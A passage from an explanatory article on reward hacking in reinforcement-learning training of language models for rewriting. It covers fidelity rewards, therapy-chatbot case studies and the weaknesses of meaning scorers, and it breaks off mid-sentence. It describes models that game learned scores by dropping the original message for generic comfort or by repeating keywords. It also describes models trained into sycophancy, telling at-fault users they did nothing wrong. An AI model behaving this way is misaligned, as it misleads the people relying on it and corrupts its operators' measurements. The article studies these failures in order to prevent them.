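# Semantic-fidelity rewards as a guard against proxy exploitation in language-model rewriting

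## Training a model to rewrite text for a learned score

Language models can rewrite text to make a chatbot's reply warmer, an official notice plainer, or a blunt email more polite. Developers often improve a model's rewriting through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, a program scores it, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In rewriting, the score usually comes from a second model that rates a quality such as empathy, style or readability. Training raises these ratings, but often because the rewrites drop or alter what the original said, so designers add a second reward for preserving the meaning.

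### One step of training

The model being trained is called the *policy* because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output. Each training step starts with a source text, whose meaning the rewrite should preserve. The policy samples one or more rewrites, and because sampling is random, they differ. One might soften the opening, another might add a sentence of sympathy, and another might leave out a clause. A scorer gives each rewrite a number, and the update adjusts the policy's parameters based on the scores.

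Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the update as the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled text more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the text was. The update therefore makes the text more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. A training run repeats this many times. For example, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used two million samples to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or descriptive style.

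Raw scores work poorly as multipliers. If a scorer returns values between 0 and 1, every score is positive, so a single update makes bad rewrites more likely along with good ones, and the differences between scores have their effect only over many samples. Most algorithms therefore use the *advantage*, which is how much better an output scored than expected. They differ in how they estimate the expected score.

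Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a further network, the value model, to predict at each token (a word or piece of a word) how much reward the finished text will earn. PPO also limits the size of each update by tracking the ratio between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that generated the sample. Once that ratio passes a set limit in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the update. With a limit of 20 per cent, a well-rewarded token that started at a probability of 0.10 stops contributing above 0.12 until the policy generates new samples.

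Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced by DeepSeek, saves memory by removing the value model. It samples several rewrites of the same source text and scores each one. To calculate a rewrite's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's average score from the rewrite's score and divides the result by the spread of scores in the group. Every token in the rewrite is given this same advantage. Training makes rewrites that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

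Many training runs with either algorithm also include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The starting model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning.

In PPO and GRPO, the score is the only training signal for quality. If the scorer is given the rewrite but not the source text, it scores a warm reply to the wrong question as highly as a warm reply to the right one.

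### How the score rises while the text gets worse

A learned score of this kind is a *proxy reward*, a substitute for a quality that people want but cannot compute directly. *Proxy exploitation*, which most of the literature calls reward hacking, means raising the score without improving that quality, or while harming it.

*A Multilingual Virtual Guide for Self-Attachment Technique* (Law, Hu and colleagues, 2023) presents a Mandarin chatbot that guides people through self-administered therapy exercises. Suppose the chatbot asks whether an exercise caused the user distress, so that it can stop recommending exercises that went badly. A good empathetic rewrite would keep the question but phrase it more gently. Another rewrite might drop the question and tell the user that they are doing wonderfully, that all their emotions are welcome and that they are not alone, which would suit almost any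 point in any conversation. An empathy classifier may well rate this second rewrite higher because all of it is comforting.

For *An Empathetic AI Coach for Self-Attachment Therapy* (2022), Alazraki, Ghachem and colleagues paid crowd workers to rewrite 45 stock chatbot lines empathetically and collected 2,143 rewrites. Three annotators then rated 1,100 of them for empathy on a scale from 0 to 2. One rewrite opens with sympathy, asks whether the user's trouble is recent, and ends with reassurance; only the middle sentence conveys the original line. Rewrites of two or three sentences received higher ratings on average than single sentences, and Alazraki and colleagues suggest that the extra sentences often carry the politeness and compassion. They had also discarded submissions containing unrelated text. A classifier fitted to these ratings is therefore trained on many examples in which added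 comfort raises the rating, and hardly any in which the original message is missing.

A classifier's accuracy on held-out examples doesn't show how well it will score the texts that reinforcement learning produces. Law and colleagues trained an empathy classifier on a translation of the same data, measured its accuracy at 90 per cent, and used its output as a reward. They measured that accuracy on rewrites by people who were trying to do the task, whereas reinforcement learning repeatedly selects for whatever the classifier overrates. Ziegler and colleagues noted that a reward model trained on the starting model's samples faces a large shift in its inputs once the policy has changed. A frozen model can't adapt to this shift, so they kept collecting human judgements during training and refitted theirs. This mattered for summarisation, where labellers preferred the policy trained this way 71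 per cent of the time on one dataset, but made little difference for the simpler style tasks.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace the problem to compression. People care about many features of a text, but a scorer reduces them to one number, so texts of very different quality end up with the same score. Training then favours surface features that raise the score without improving the text, such as length or an agreeable tone, because they are easier to produce than real quality. Early in training, the proxy score and the quality tend to rise together; later, the score keeps rising while the quality falls. The survey reviews experiments in which this gap grew predictably with the strength of optimisation. Lambert distinguishes this effect from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on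 new ones. Here the policy earns higher scores on new examples too, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality.

### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea precise. Write J_true(π) for the average true reward that a policy π earns, and J_proxy(π) for its average proxy reward. The proxy is *hackable* if the set of available policies contains two, π and π′, such that

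J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

This means that some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the second robot earns twice the true reward. An empathy score that doesn't account for the message has the same flaw.

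Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, raising a proxy is guaranteed never to lower the true reward only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. A random policy's expected reward is a weighted average, so the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. For example, suppose three rewrites, A, B and C, have true worth 0, 1 and 3 and proxy scores 0, 2 and 3, so the proxy ranks them correctly. A policy that picks A or C by a coin toss averages 1.5 on both measures. Switching to a policy that always picks B raises the proxy score to 2 but lowers the true worth to 1.

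Language models sample their outputs at random, so the theorem applies to them, and adding a reward for meaning does not avoid it unless the combined reward ranks policies perfectly. But the definition is deliberately strict, because one possible harmful change is enough to make a proxy hackable. Skalse and colleagues leave open how far limited training can be safe. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead judge a proxy against a reference policy. In the version that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. For rewriting, the natural reference is the starting model, which brings the definition closer to something an experiment can test, by checking whether rewrites are worse after training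 than before.

### Adding a reward for meaning

The usual remedy is a *composite reward*:

r = r_proxy + w × r_fidelity

Here r_fidelity is the *fidelity term*, which rewards keeping the meaning of the source text, and w is a weight the designer chooses. Law and colleagues added such a term to their empathy reward because, without it, training could favour highly empathetic lines that carried the wrong message. In the survey's language, the fidelity term restores some of what compression had removed from the reward.

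The easiest way to raise an empathy score is to change the subject, and the fidelity term penalizes that. With this term, an exploit raises the total reward only if the proxy reward it gains exceeds w times the fidelity it loses. The invented scores below, for four rewrites of the chatbot's question about distress, illustrate how much the outcome depends on w.

| Rewrite | Proxy | Fidelity | Total, w = 0.1 | Total, w = 1 | Total, w = 5 |
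|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the question gently | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 1.60 | 5.20 |
| Generic comfort, no question | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Source text copied unchanged | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 5.30 |
| Repeated keywords and kind words | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.95 | 5.95 |

Outside the last row, generic comfort still wins at w = 0.1 because the proxy score outweighs the fidelity term. With these numbers, the gentle question scores higher once w passes 0.25. In practice, nobody knows the threshold beforehand, and it changes as the policy finds rewrites with higher proxy scores. Law and colleagues found that their results varied significantly with the weights, which made tuning hard.

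Raising w causes a different failure, in which the policy satisfies the fidelity term by copying the source instead of rewriting it. Above w = 4, the unchanged source text scores higher than the gentle question, because any rewording lowers fidelity slightly and copying doesn't lower it at all. Ziegler and colleagues found a similar problem in summarisation. They had told their labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. The policies became what they call "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the article and skipped the irrelevant opening.

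The rewrite in the last row matches the copy on fidelity and beats every other rewrite on the proxy, so it wins whatever the weight w. When Law and colleagues tried removing a penalty for repeated words, the model began repeating keywords and empathetic terms, which exploited the semantic and empathy rewards together. A fidelity scorer is also a learned or automatic score that makes errors, and it can overrate the same outputs as the proxy.

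The rewrites alone don't always show which of these failures occurred. Elahimanesh, Salehi and colleagues (2023) used much the same reward for a Farsi chatbot in *From Words and Exercises to Wellness*. They found that the rewrites still strayed from the source text, so they added another similarity term. The drift alone does not show whether the first term had too little weight or its scorer gave high scores too easily.

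### What would show that the fidelity term works

A rising fidelity score during training is weak evidence that the fidelity term helps preserve meaning, because training raises any score included in the reward. A better test is an ablation, in which the experimenter trains two policies that differ only in whether the reward includes the fidelity term, then compares how well their rewrites preserve meaning.

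The comparison needs a measure of meaning that was not used in training. Lambert describes how Bai and colleagues split a set of human preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one model and tracked its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, the score kept rising on the first model but not on the second. A held-out scorer can reveal when a policy exploits the quirks of a single model, but it probably won't reveal the use of quirks that both models learned from the same kind of data.

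People are the better judges, provided they read the source text beside the rewrite. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labellers whose judgements trained it, since the model may have learned to suit their habits. Some of their own labellers seem to have checked summaries for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, which a policy that copies would pass easily. The judges should rate the target quality as well as the meaning, because a policy that returned every source text unchanged would pass a test of meaning alone.

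One training run with the fidelity term and one without are rarely enough to show its effect. Law and colleagues report very different outcomes from one PPO run to the next, and Ziegler and colleagues found that runs differing only in their random seed could end at quite different distances from the starting model. An experimenter who trains each version once can easily mistake this random variation for the effect of the fidelity term.

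## Empathetic rewriting in therapy chatbots

The Mandarin therapy chatbot shows how a fidelity term works, because Law and colleagues describe each part of its reward. A flowchart determines what the chatbot must communicate next, and the program retrieves a line for that step from a pool prepared in advance. Law and colleagues used reinforcement learning to fill the pool with warmer and more varied versions of the chatbot's stock lines. They prepared the lines beforehand mainly for safety, so that a person could read each one before any user did. A rewrite that loses the original meaning is especially harmful in this design, because the next step in the flowchart often depends on the user's answer.

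### The Mandarin chatbot's reward

The policy was a Chinese version of GPT-2. Law and colleagues first trained it on example rewrites and then continued with PPO. The examples came from the English collection of 45 stock lines and their crowd-written rewrites. The team ran these through Google Translate and corrected them by hand twice, once for errors that changed the meaning and once to add natural Mandarin expressions. The reward was a weighted sum:

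r = w_e r_e + w_f r_f + w_s r_s

Law and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual language model, to classify lines into three levels of empathy. The empathy reward, r_e, uses this classifier's *logit* for the "highly empathetic" class, which is its raw score before conversion into a probability.

The semantic reward, r_s, is the fidelity term. A second XLM-R classifier predicts which stock line a rewrite came from, and r_s is the classifier's logit for the correct line. This classifier was 96 per cent accurate on rewrites by people.

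The fluency reward is r_f = 1/PPL − RP, where PPL is perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. RP is a penalty that grows with every repeated word, excluding very common ones.

These terms have very different scales. The translated lines had an average perplexity of 18 to 20, so 1/PPL was about 0.05, and a rewrite with twice the perplexity would lose only about 0.025. Logits can easily differ by several points. The weights therefore have to correct for scale as well as reflect the designers' priorities, which may be part of why small changes to them mattered so much.

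### Meaning as a choice among 45 lines

Sorting sentences into a fixed set of stock lines is a suitable way to measure meaning for this chatbot. The collection has about 48 rewrites of each line. Their writers chose different words and added different kinds of sympathy, so the rewrites of one line share mostly its message. A classifier can sort them accurately only by relying on that message and discounting the sympathy, which appears in rewrites of every line. A generic reassurance has no strong connection to any one line, so it should get a low logit for the correct one. A gentle rewording keeps its score even if it shares few words with the original, whereas a measure based on word overlap would penalise it.

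The classifier only has to learn what separates the 45 lines from one another, however. Suppose that just one of them mentions distress. The word alone may then be enough to identify the line, and each of these invented rewrites could score highly:

- Did the exercise cause you any distress?
- The exercise won't cause you any distress.
- I'm so sorry that the exercise caused you distress.

The training data does little to teach the classifier to separate a faithful rewrite from one that reverses the line's meaning. The people who wrote the examples were trying to rewrite the line faithfully, so they had no reason to reverse it, and no class exists for reversed versions. The classifier can also miss additions. If a rewrite asks the right question and then promises that the exercise will cure the user's anxiety, it still contains the words that identify the question. The method also works only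 for lines with a set of human rewrites to learn from, so each new stock line needs its own examples and a retrained classifier.

Using a logit as the reward adds a further weakness. The classifier converts the logits z into probabilities with the formula

p_correct = exp(z_correct) / Σ exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all the lines. Suppose the other 44 logits are zero. Raising the correct logit from 10 to 15 moves the probability from 0.998 to 0.99999, which is hardly a change, but it adds five points to a reward based on the logit. The policy can therefore keep earning more by adding further cues long after the message is unmistakable.

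This would help explain why removing the repetition penalty led to repeated keywords and empathetic terms. Each repetition could raise a logit, and inverse perplexity probably did little to discourage repetition, because language models predict repeated words easily. Law and colleagues didn't compare logits with probabilities, so the explanation is untested.

### What users thought of the Mandarin versions

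Because PPO's results varied so much between runs, Law and colleagues also built a supervised version. They trained GPT-2 to turn a low-empathy line into a high-empathy one, given the user's emotional state, and added a second objective that favoured outputs the empathy classifier would label highly empathetic. This version has no semantic reward, so any preservation of meaning has to come from the target texts it learns to imitate.

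Bilingual volunteers used the chatbot once a day for five days and then said whether they agreed with a series of statements about it.

| Share of participants who agreed | Reinforcement learning | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot came across as highly empathetic | 85% | 86% |
| Its responses were fluent and natural | 96% | 77% |
| It was engaging | 85% | 93% |

The groups were too small for most of these differences to mean much. The whole study had 42 participants, and Law and colleagues give the sizes of its three trials as 13, 14 and 27. In a group of 14, one person accounts for seven percentage points, so a single changed answer would remove nearly all of the gap in engagement. The gap in fluency is wider, but it also comes down to a few people. Only the trial of 27 could produce a figure of 96 per cent, with 26 people satisfied and one dissatisfied, while 77 per cent matches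 10 satisfied and three dissatisfied in the trial of 13.

The trial is even weaker evidence about fidelity. The reported questions covered empathy, fluency, engagement, usefulness and how well the chatbot guessed emotions, but not whether a line carried the right message. Participants would have struggled to judge that without seeing the stock line. They also saw only a selection of the policy's output. Law and colleagues kept only lines that the classifier rated highly empathetic, then inspected them by hand for toxic or distressing content and found none in the final model's output. They describe this inspection as a safety check, but a reader would probably also notice a question that had turned into a compliment. Good ratings could therefore reflect either a faithful policy or careful inspection.

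### The Farsi chatbot's extra similarity term

Elahimanesh and colleagues used the same method with ParsGPT-2, a Farsi language model. They translated the English collection, then used GPT-3.5 to write more lines in formal and informal Farsi for each step of the conversation. Their meaning classifier was 96.9 per cent accurate, slightly better than the Mandarin one, but their policy's rewrites were further from the input. The comparison is loose because the two projects also used different language models and data.

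As a remedy, Elahimanesh and colleagues added a fourth term with its own weight, r_sim, which measures similarity between embeddings of the input and the rewrite. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a sentence, and sentences with related meanings tend to have similar lists. The researchers computed the embeddings with ParsBERT, another Farsi model, and rewarded the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

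The new term depends on the particular sentence that the policy received, whereas the class logit depends only on the rewrite and the label of the correct class. For example, if the input is a question about whether an exercise caused distress *yesterday evening*, a rewrite that omits the time still belongs to the right class. Its logit may not fall, but its cosine similarity would probably drop slightly. This difference matters more when each step of the conversation has many versions, as in the enlarged Farsi collection. Elahimanesh and colleagues don't analyse the drift at this level, and report only that the semantic reward was not enough to tie the rewrite to its context.

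They also rescaled the rewards to run from −1 to 1, using the smallest and largest values of each:

scaled value = 2 × (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) − 1

If a classifier's logits ranged from −4 to 12, for example, a logit of 8 would become 0.5. This removes much of the mismatch in units that the Mandarin reward had, although one extreme value can widen the range and compress the other values. Elahimanesh and colleagues then tuned the weights by hand, and used a KL penalty to discourage abrupt changes.

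The trained policy produced a pool of 152,000 lines. At each step, the chatbot picked a line at random from the part of the pool for that step half of the time. Otherwise, it chose the line whose embedding was closest to the conversation so far. After ten days of use, 51 volunteers gave it an average of 7.34 out of 10 for empathy and 7.58 for engagement. Around a quarter gave a score of 5 or lower on each question. In written comments, four people found the answers rigid and three wanted more empathy.

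Neither chatbot paper reports a numerical ablation of the semantic reward. The Farsi model's drift during training is evidence that the classifier alone was too weak, but it doesn't measure how much meaning the similarity term preserved or how much it reduced empathy.

### PARTNER and its ablations

An earlier system, PARTNER, provides the best numerical comparison. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained it in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* to edit replies on TalkLife, where volunteers answer people looking for support. PARTNER receives the original post and a volunteer's reply. It works through the reply two sentences at a time, and at each step it inserts a sentence, replaces one or stops. Sentences it leaves alone stay unchanged, so much of the protection for the volunteer's message comes from the edit format.

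The reward again uses a classifier for empathy and inverse perplexity for fluency. The classifier, which is about 80 per cent accurate, scores empathy from 0 to 6, and the empathy term is the change in that score. Two further terms discourage sentences that don't belong. For the coherence term, Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish pairs of sentences from the same reply from random pairs. The term rewards the average probability that a new sentence belongs with the ones already there.

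The other term measures how closely the reply is tied to the post it answers:

r_m = λ log p(reply | post) + (1 − λ) log p(post | reply)

Sharma and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which gives the two terms equal weight. The second term discourages generic comfort by rewarding replies that help a language model predict the person's post. A reply of only "I understand how you feel" could answer almost any post, so it helps little, while one that mentions the person's manic episodes helps more.

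Neither term compares the whole edited reply with the volunteer's original. Coherence comes closest, but a sentence can fit its neighbours and still change what they convey. In one published example, a person writes that they overthink everything their friends say and are sick of being paranoid. The volunteer replies that they understand and feel the same way. PARTNER keeps both sentences but adds one before them about how hard it is to be with "such people", which shifts the blame from the person's own overthinking to the friends. In a more successful example, the volunteer asks what happened between two friends, and PARTNER keeps the question, adding a word of sympathy before it and a follow-up after it.

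In the same experiment, the empathy classifier rewarded generic comfort. One baseline, a style-transfer model, produced nearly the same text for every post, such as "I'm sorry to hear that." Its output had only 0.02 per cent as many distinct word pairs as words, but the classifier rated its replies 0.97 points higher than the originals. BART, a general text-to-text model, made the fewest changes of any system and lowered the empathy score by 0.06 points, while PARTNER raised it by 1.64.

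Sharma and colleagues then removed parts of PARTNER's training:

| Version | Gain in empathy | Coherence | Edit rate | Overlap with expert rewrites (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 1.64 | 0.303 | 0.97 | 0.139 |
| No coherence term | 1.61 | 0.301 | 1.01 | 0.134 |
| No term linking reply and post | 1.61 | 0.308 | 1.01 | 0.130 |
| No reinforcement learning | 0.75 | 0.294 | 1.03 | 0.128 |

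The edit rate is the number of changes divided by the length of the original reply. BLEU here measures word overlap with rewrites by graduate students in clinical psychology.

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the gain in empathy, but removing either of the reward terms meant to guard against proxy exploitation changed very little. Removing the coherence reward lowered measured coherence by less than one per cent, and coherence was slightly higher without the term that links reply and post. Human judges preferred the full version for empathy about 55 per cent of the time, a small but statistically significant effect.

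The weights explain part of this. Sharma and colleagues gave the coherence term, a probability, a weight of 0.1, so it could add at most 0.1 to the reward, while a one-point gain in empathy added 1. The edit format and the initial training on examples may also have kept the output coherent without help from the reward. The ablation therefore shows that these terms did little at these weights, in a system that already limited what the policy could change. It can't establish what a stronger term would do for a policy that rewrites whole replies freely, like the ones behind the Mandarin and Farsi chatbots.

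The empathy figures also come from the classifier that supplied the training reward. Six graduate students in clinical psychology provided a more independent comparison. They preferred PARTNER to all the baselines for empathy and specificity, and they preferred expert rewrites to PARTNER's 80 to 90 per cent of the time. But Sharma and colleagues asked them only about empathy, fluency and specificity, so no one rated whether the rewrites kept the volunteer's message.

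### Live conversation without a source text

More recent empathy training often has the model hold a conversation, so there is no original reply to preserve. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on conversations with a simulated user, played by another language model with a personality, a problem, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulator updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The reward is the score at the end of the conversation, divided by 100.

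Training the model on the simulator's emotion score raised its result on a benchmark of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leading model on that benchmark at the time. Wang and colleagues argue that the emotion score avoids the reward hacking that affects learned reward models, because the simulator derives each change through explicit reasoning about the user's character and goals. They also found that the model didn't raise its score simply by writing more. However, the score still comes from a language model's judgement, and by default the same simulator supplied both the training reward and the benchmark result.

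Their own comparison gives some reason for doubt. The model that scored 79.2 had to write out its reasoning before each reply. Models trained without that step tended to settle on generic reassurance such as "You're not alone", yet they still scored 61.7 with PPO and 68.3 with GRPO. Generic comfort apparently gets a fairly high score from this simulator too, although a separate judge model did rate the PPO version highly for practical suggestions.

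Deeraj S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Break RLVER?*, tested the trained models on less cooperative simulated users, who manipulate the model, escalate the conflict or demand unconditional validation. They ran 480 conversations across eight conditions and designed the scoring to penalise formulaic replies. The best RLVER model scored 0.963, against 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size, and none of its conversations collapsed. It was also better at detecting users' hidden intentions. The trained model had become better at improving the simulated user's mood, but a separate measure showed no significant improvement in how well it tracked the user's emotional state. Deeraj S K and colleagues limit this conclusion to the family of simulators they used.

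The user's own message can substitute for a source text. *PERM* (2026) has the model write an analysis of the user's situation before it replies. Three judge scores measure whether the analysis captures how the user sees things, how warm the reply is, and whether the reply meets the user's needs. The reward combines them so that a low score on any one pulls down the total. This ties the analysis to the user's message, but the reply could still leave out an unwelcome part of it. When *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) trained the same Qwen model with this method, the model's score on the counselling benchmark CounselBench rose from 3.59 to 3.92, but the training did not correct its sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts.

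Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, measured this kind of loss directly. In RLVER's training set, 24.6 per cent of simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained models with shares of such users ranging from none to half, and tested them on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and the community votes on who was at fault. The vote provides an outside reference for what an honest reply should convey, which the training reward lacks.

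The original model told 34 per cent of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. Training without validation-seeking users left that figure about the same, and each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such users raised it by 3 to 4 points. Explicitly asking for honesty made almost no difference. The rate rose by 11 points for posters who did so and by 13 for those who made no request. The models became more likely to side with posters whether or not they were at fault, though they could still tell the two groups apart as well as before.

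When Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotion score with a rating of the whole conversation from a model that wasn't told what the user wanted, about three quarters of the effect remained by one judge's count. The conversation still included the user's reactions, so the rating probably reflected the user's preference for validation. Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy barely detected the change in the models' behavior. Zhang and colleagues also tested publicly released empathy models. Five of the six usable ones, including RLVER's GRPO model, were more likely than their base models to reassure at-fault posters who had asked for honesty, but the released models differ from their base models in too many ways to isolate the cause.

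## Measuring whether the meaning survived

The Mandarin and Farsi chatbots used a classifier that matches each rewrite to one of a fixed set of stock lines. Most rewriting tasks have no such set, so the fidelity scorer has to compare two texts directly. Suppose a clinic wants friendlier notices, and one source text reads "Take 2 tablets with food each morning, and call the clinic if the rash spreads." A policy might produce any of these rewrites:

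- Paraphrase: Every morning, have 2 tablets with a meal. If your rash gets bigger, phone the clinic.
- Negation added: Take 2 tablets with food each morning, and do not call the clinic if the rash spreads.
- Number changed: Take 4 tablets with food each morning, and call the clinic if the rash spreads.
- Clause dropped: Take 2 tablets with food each morning.

Only the paraphrase is safe to send to a patient. The table shows how each type of scorer should respond, based on how that type works.

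| Fidelity scorer | Paraphrase | Negation added | Number changed | Clause dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BLEU) | Far too low | Stays high | Stays high | Falls sharply |
| Reconstruction by a reverse model | Low if the wording is hard to guess | Falls | Falls | Falls sharply |
| Cosine of sentence embeddings | High | Stays high | Stays high | Falls somewhat |
| Token matching (BERTScore) | Fairly high | Stays high | Stays high | Falls only if the formula includes recall |
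| Learned quality metric (COMET) | High | Falls a little | Falls a little | Falls |
| Entailment in both directions | High | Falls sharply | Falls sharply | Falls sharply in one direction |
| Language model as judge | High | Falls | Falls | Falls |

### Word overlap and reconstruction

BLEU, a long-established score for machine translation, counts the runs of one to four words that a text shares with a comparison text, which here is the source:

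BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₂, for example, is the share of the rewrite's two-word sequences that also occur in the source. The brevity penalty B equals 1 if the rewrite is at least as long as the source, and exp(1 − source length / rewrite length) otherwise.

With capitals and punctuation ignored, the rewrite with the wrong dose has a BLEU score of 0.87, and the one with the added negation scores 0.76. The shortened rewrite scores 0.32, entirely because of the brevity penalty, since all its words come from the source. The paraphrase scores 0 because it shares no run of four words with the source. BLEU therefore ranks the only faithful rewrite last, and using it as a fidelity term would penalise the policy for rewriting at all.

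Reconstruction measures how easily a second model can recover the source from the rewrite. Luo, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, trained one model to turn informal text into formal text and another to do the reverse. If x is the source and y′ the rewrite, the fidelity term for the first model is

r_fidelity = P(x | y′),

the probability that the reverse model assigns to the exact source text when its input is the rewrite. PARTNER's reward used a similar idea when it favoured replies that helped a language model predict the original post.

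All three faulty rewrites should score low on this measure, because to recover the source, the reverse model would have to delete "do not", change 4 back to 2, or add the missing warning about the rash. But the faithful paraphrase also scores low, because the reverse model has to predict the original wording from different words. Suppose it gives each of the source's 15 words a probability of 0.5 after reading the paraphrase. The probability of the whole source is then about 0.00003. After reading the negated version, it might give 14 words a probability of 0.95 and the remaining word 0.01, which makes the probability of the whole source about 0.005. In this invented example, the reversed instruction scores more than 100 times higher than the faithful one.

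The score also depends on a competent reverse model, so Luo and colleagues first trained both models on rough sentence pairs from a template-based system. They tried a simpler version of the score, in which the reverse model writes out its best guess at the source and BLEU compares the two, but it performed poorly in preliminary experiments.

### Cosine similarity of sentence embeddings

The Farsi chatbot's extra term compared sentence embeddings, which can recognise a paraphrase even when it shares few words with the source. If u and v are the embeddings of the source and the rewrite, the score is

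cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation as more similar to the headline than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored them equally. One model gave the paraphrase 0.82 and the negation 0.94. Cao attributes this to the models' emphasis on topic and sentence structure, which a negation leaves almost unchanged.

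The headline was a particularly hard case. In a larger set of sentence pairs, the models scored very close paraphrases above negations 77 per cent of the time. But for pairs that people rated as roughly equivalent, the negation scored higher in about half of cases. Negations are probably harder to detect in long sentences, because one small word has less effect on the embedding. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence about research grants, where adding "very well" produced a similarity of 0.96 and negating the sentence produced 0.98.

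Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a cosine score in a role similar to that of a fidelity term. The program under test checked whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning, and was supposed to flag any rewrite that scored below 0.60. It missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning. The lowest of them scored 0.83, and changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96. A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem, because faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, overlapping with the faulty ones.

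On the separately written half of the test, a faithful rewrite outscored a negated one in 44 per cent of pairings and one with a missing constraint in 47 per cent, both close to chance. It outscored one with a changed quantity in only 7 per cent. The samples were small, with only 10 faithful rewrites in this half. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that cosine similarity responds strongly to how much the wording changes. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, whereas a faithful rewrite changes most of the words.

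When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best embedding setups ranked the paraphrase higher 79 to 90 per cent of the time. Some embeddings therefore represent the reversal, but changes in wording can hide it. This is a serious weakness in a reward for rewriting, because the policy is meant to change the wording.

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, found similar problems with numbers. They gave 13 embedding models questions such as who owns over 15 per cent of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the figure. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent. This test is harder than noticing that 2 tablets have become 4, because the model has to represent which number is larger. The result is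 still a poor sign for scoring rewrites, where a doubled dose should count as a serious change.

### Why cosine scores bunch near the top

Raw cosine scores rarely span the full range from 0 to 1. In Cao's tests, most models gave scores of 0.2 to 0.8 to sentence pairs that people considered unrelated, and models in the E5 family gave them 0.6 to 1.

One way to understand this is to split each embedding into a part that all texts of the same kind share and a part specific to the text. Write u = m + a and v = m + b, where m is the shared part. For two unrelated texts, suppose that a and b have equal length and are at right angles to m and to each other. Then

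cos(u, v) = ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + ‖a‖²).

If the shared part supplies 80 per cent of the squared length, two unrelated texts have a similarity of 0.8. Scores for all pairs of texts, from unrelated to identical in meaning, then fall between 0.8 and 1. Rewrites of the same source fall in an even narrower range because they also share its topic.

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, ran into this while training an Italian model to explain answers to medical-school entrance questions. They rewarded similarity to an explanation by a human tutor, but subtracted similarity to an average text:

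r_fidelity = 4 × [cos(g, t) − cos(g, m)]

Here g is the embedding of the generated explanation, t is the embedding of the tutor's explanation, and m is the average embedding of a random set of texts from the dataset. The factor of 4 scales the result to roughly 0 to 1. Suppose a specific explanation has a similarity of 0.90 to t and 0.70 to m, while a generic one has similarities of 0.76 and 0.74. The specific explanation gets a reward of 0.80 and the generic one gets 0.08, although their similarities to t differ by only 0.14.

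The second cosine depends on what the policy writes, so subtracting it does more than shift the scale. It removes the part of the score that comes from a text's resemblance to everything else in the dataset. In a chatbot, that should reduce the reward for generic comforting replies. It would do little to penalize an added or dropped negation, which hardly changes either cosine.

Judge models preferred explanations from the model trained with this reward. Its Elo rating was 1,554, against 1,507 for the model trained with a word-overlap reward and 1,467 for the baseline. The gap between the two trained models corresponds to the first winning about 57 per cent of comparisons. Pappone and colleagues didn't compare the corrected score with plain cosine, so it is unknown how much the subtraction contributed.

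Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used a threshold instead. If s is the cosine similarity between the output and a reference text, the reward is

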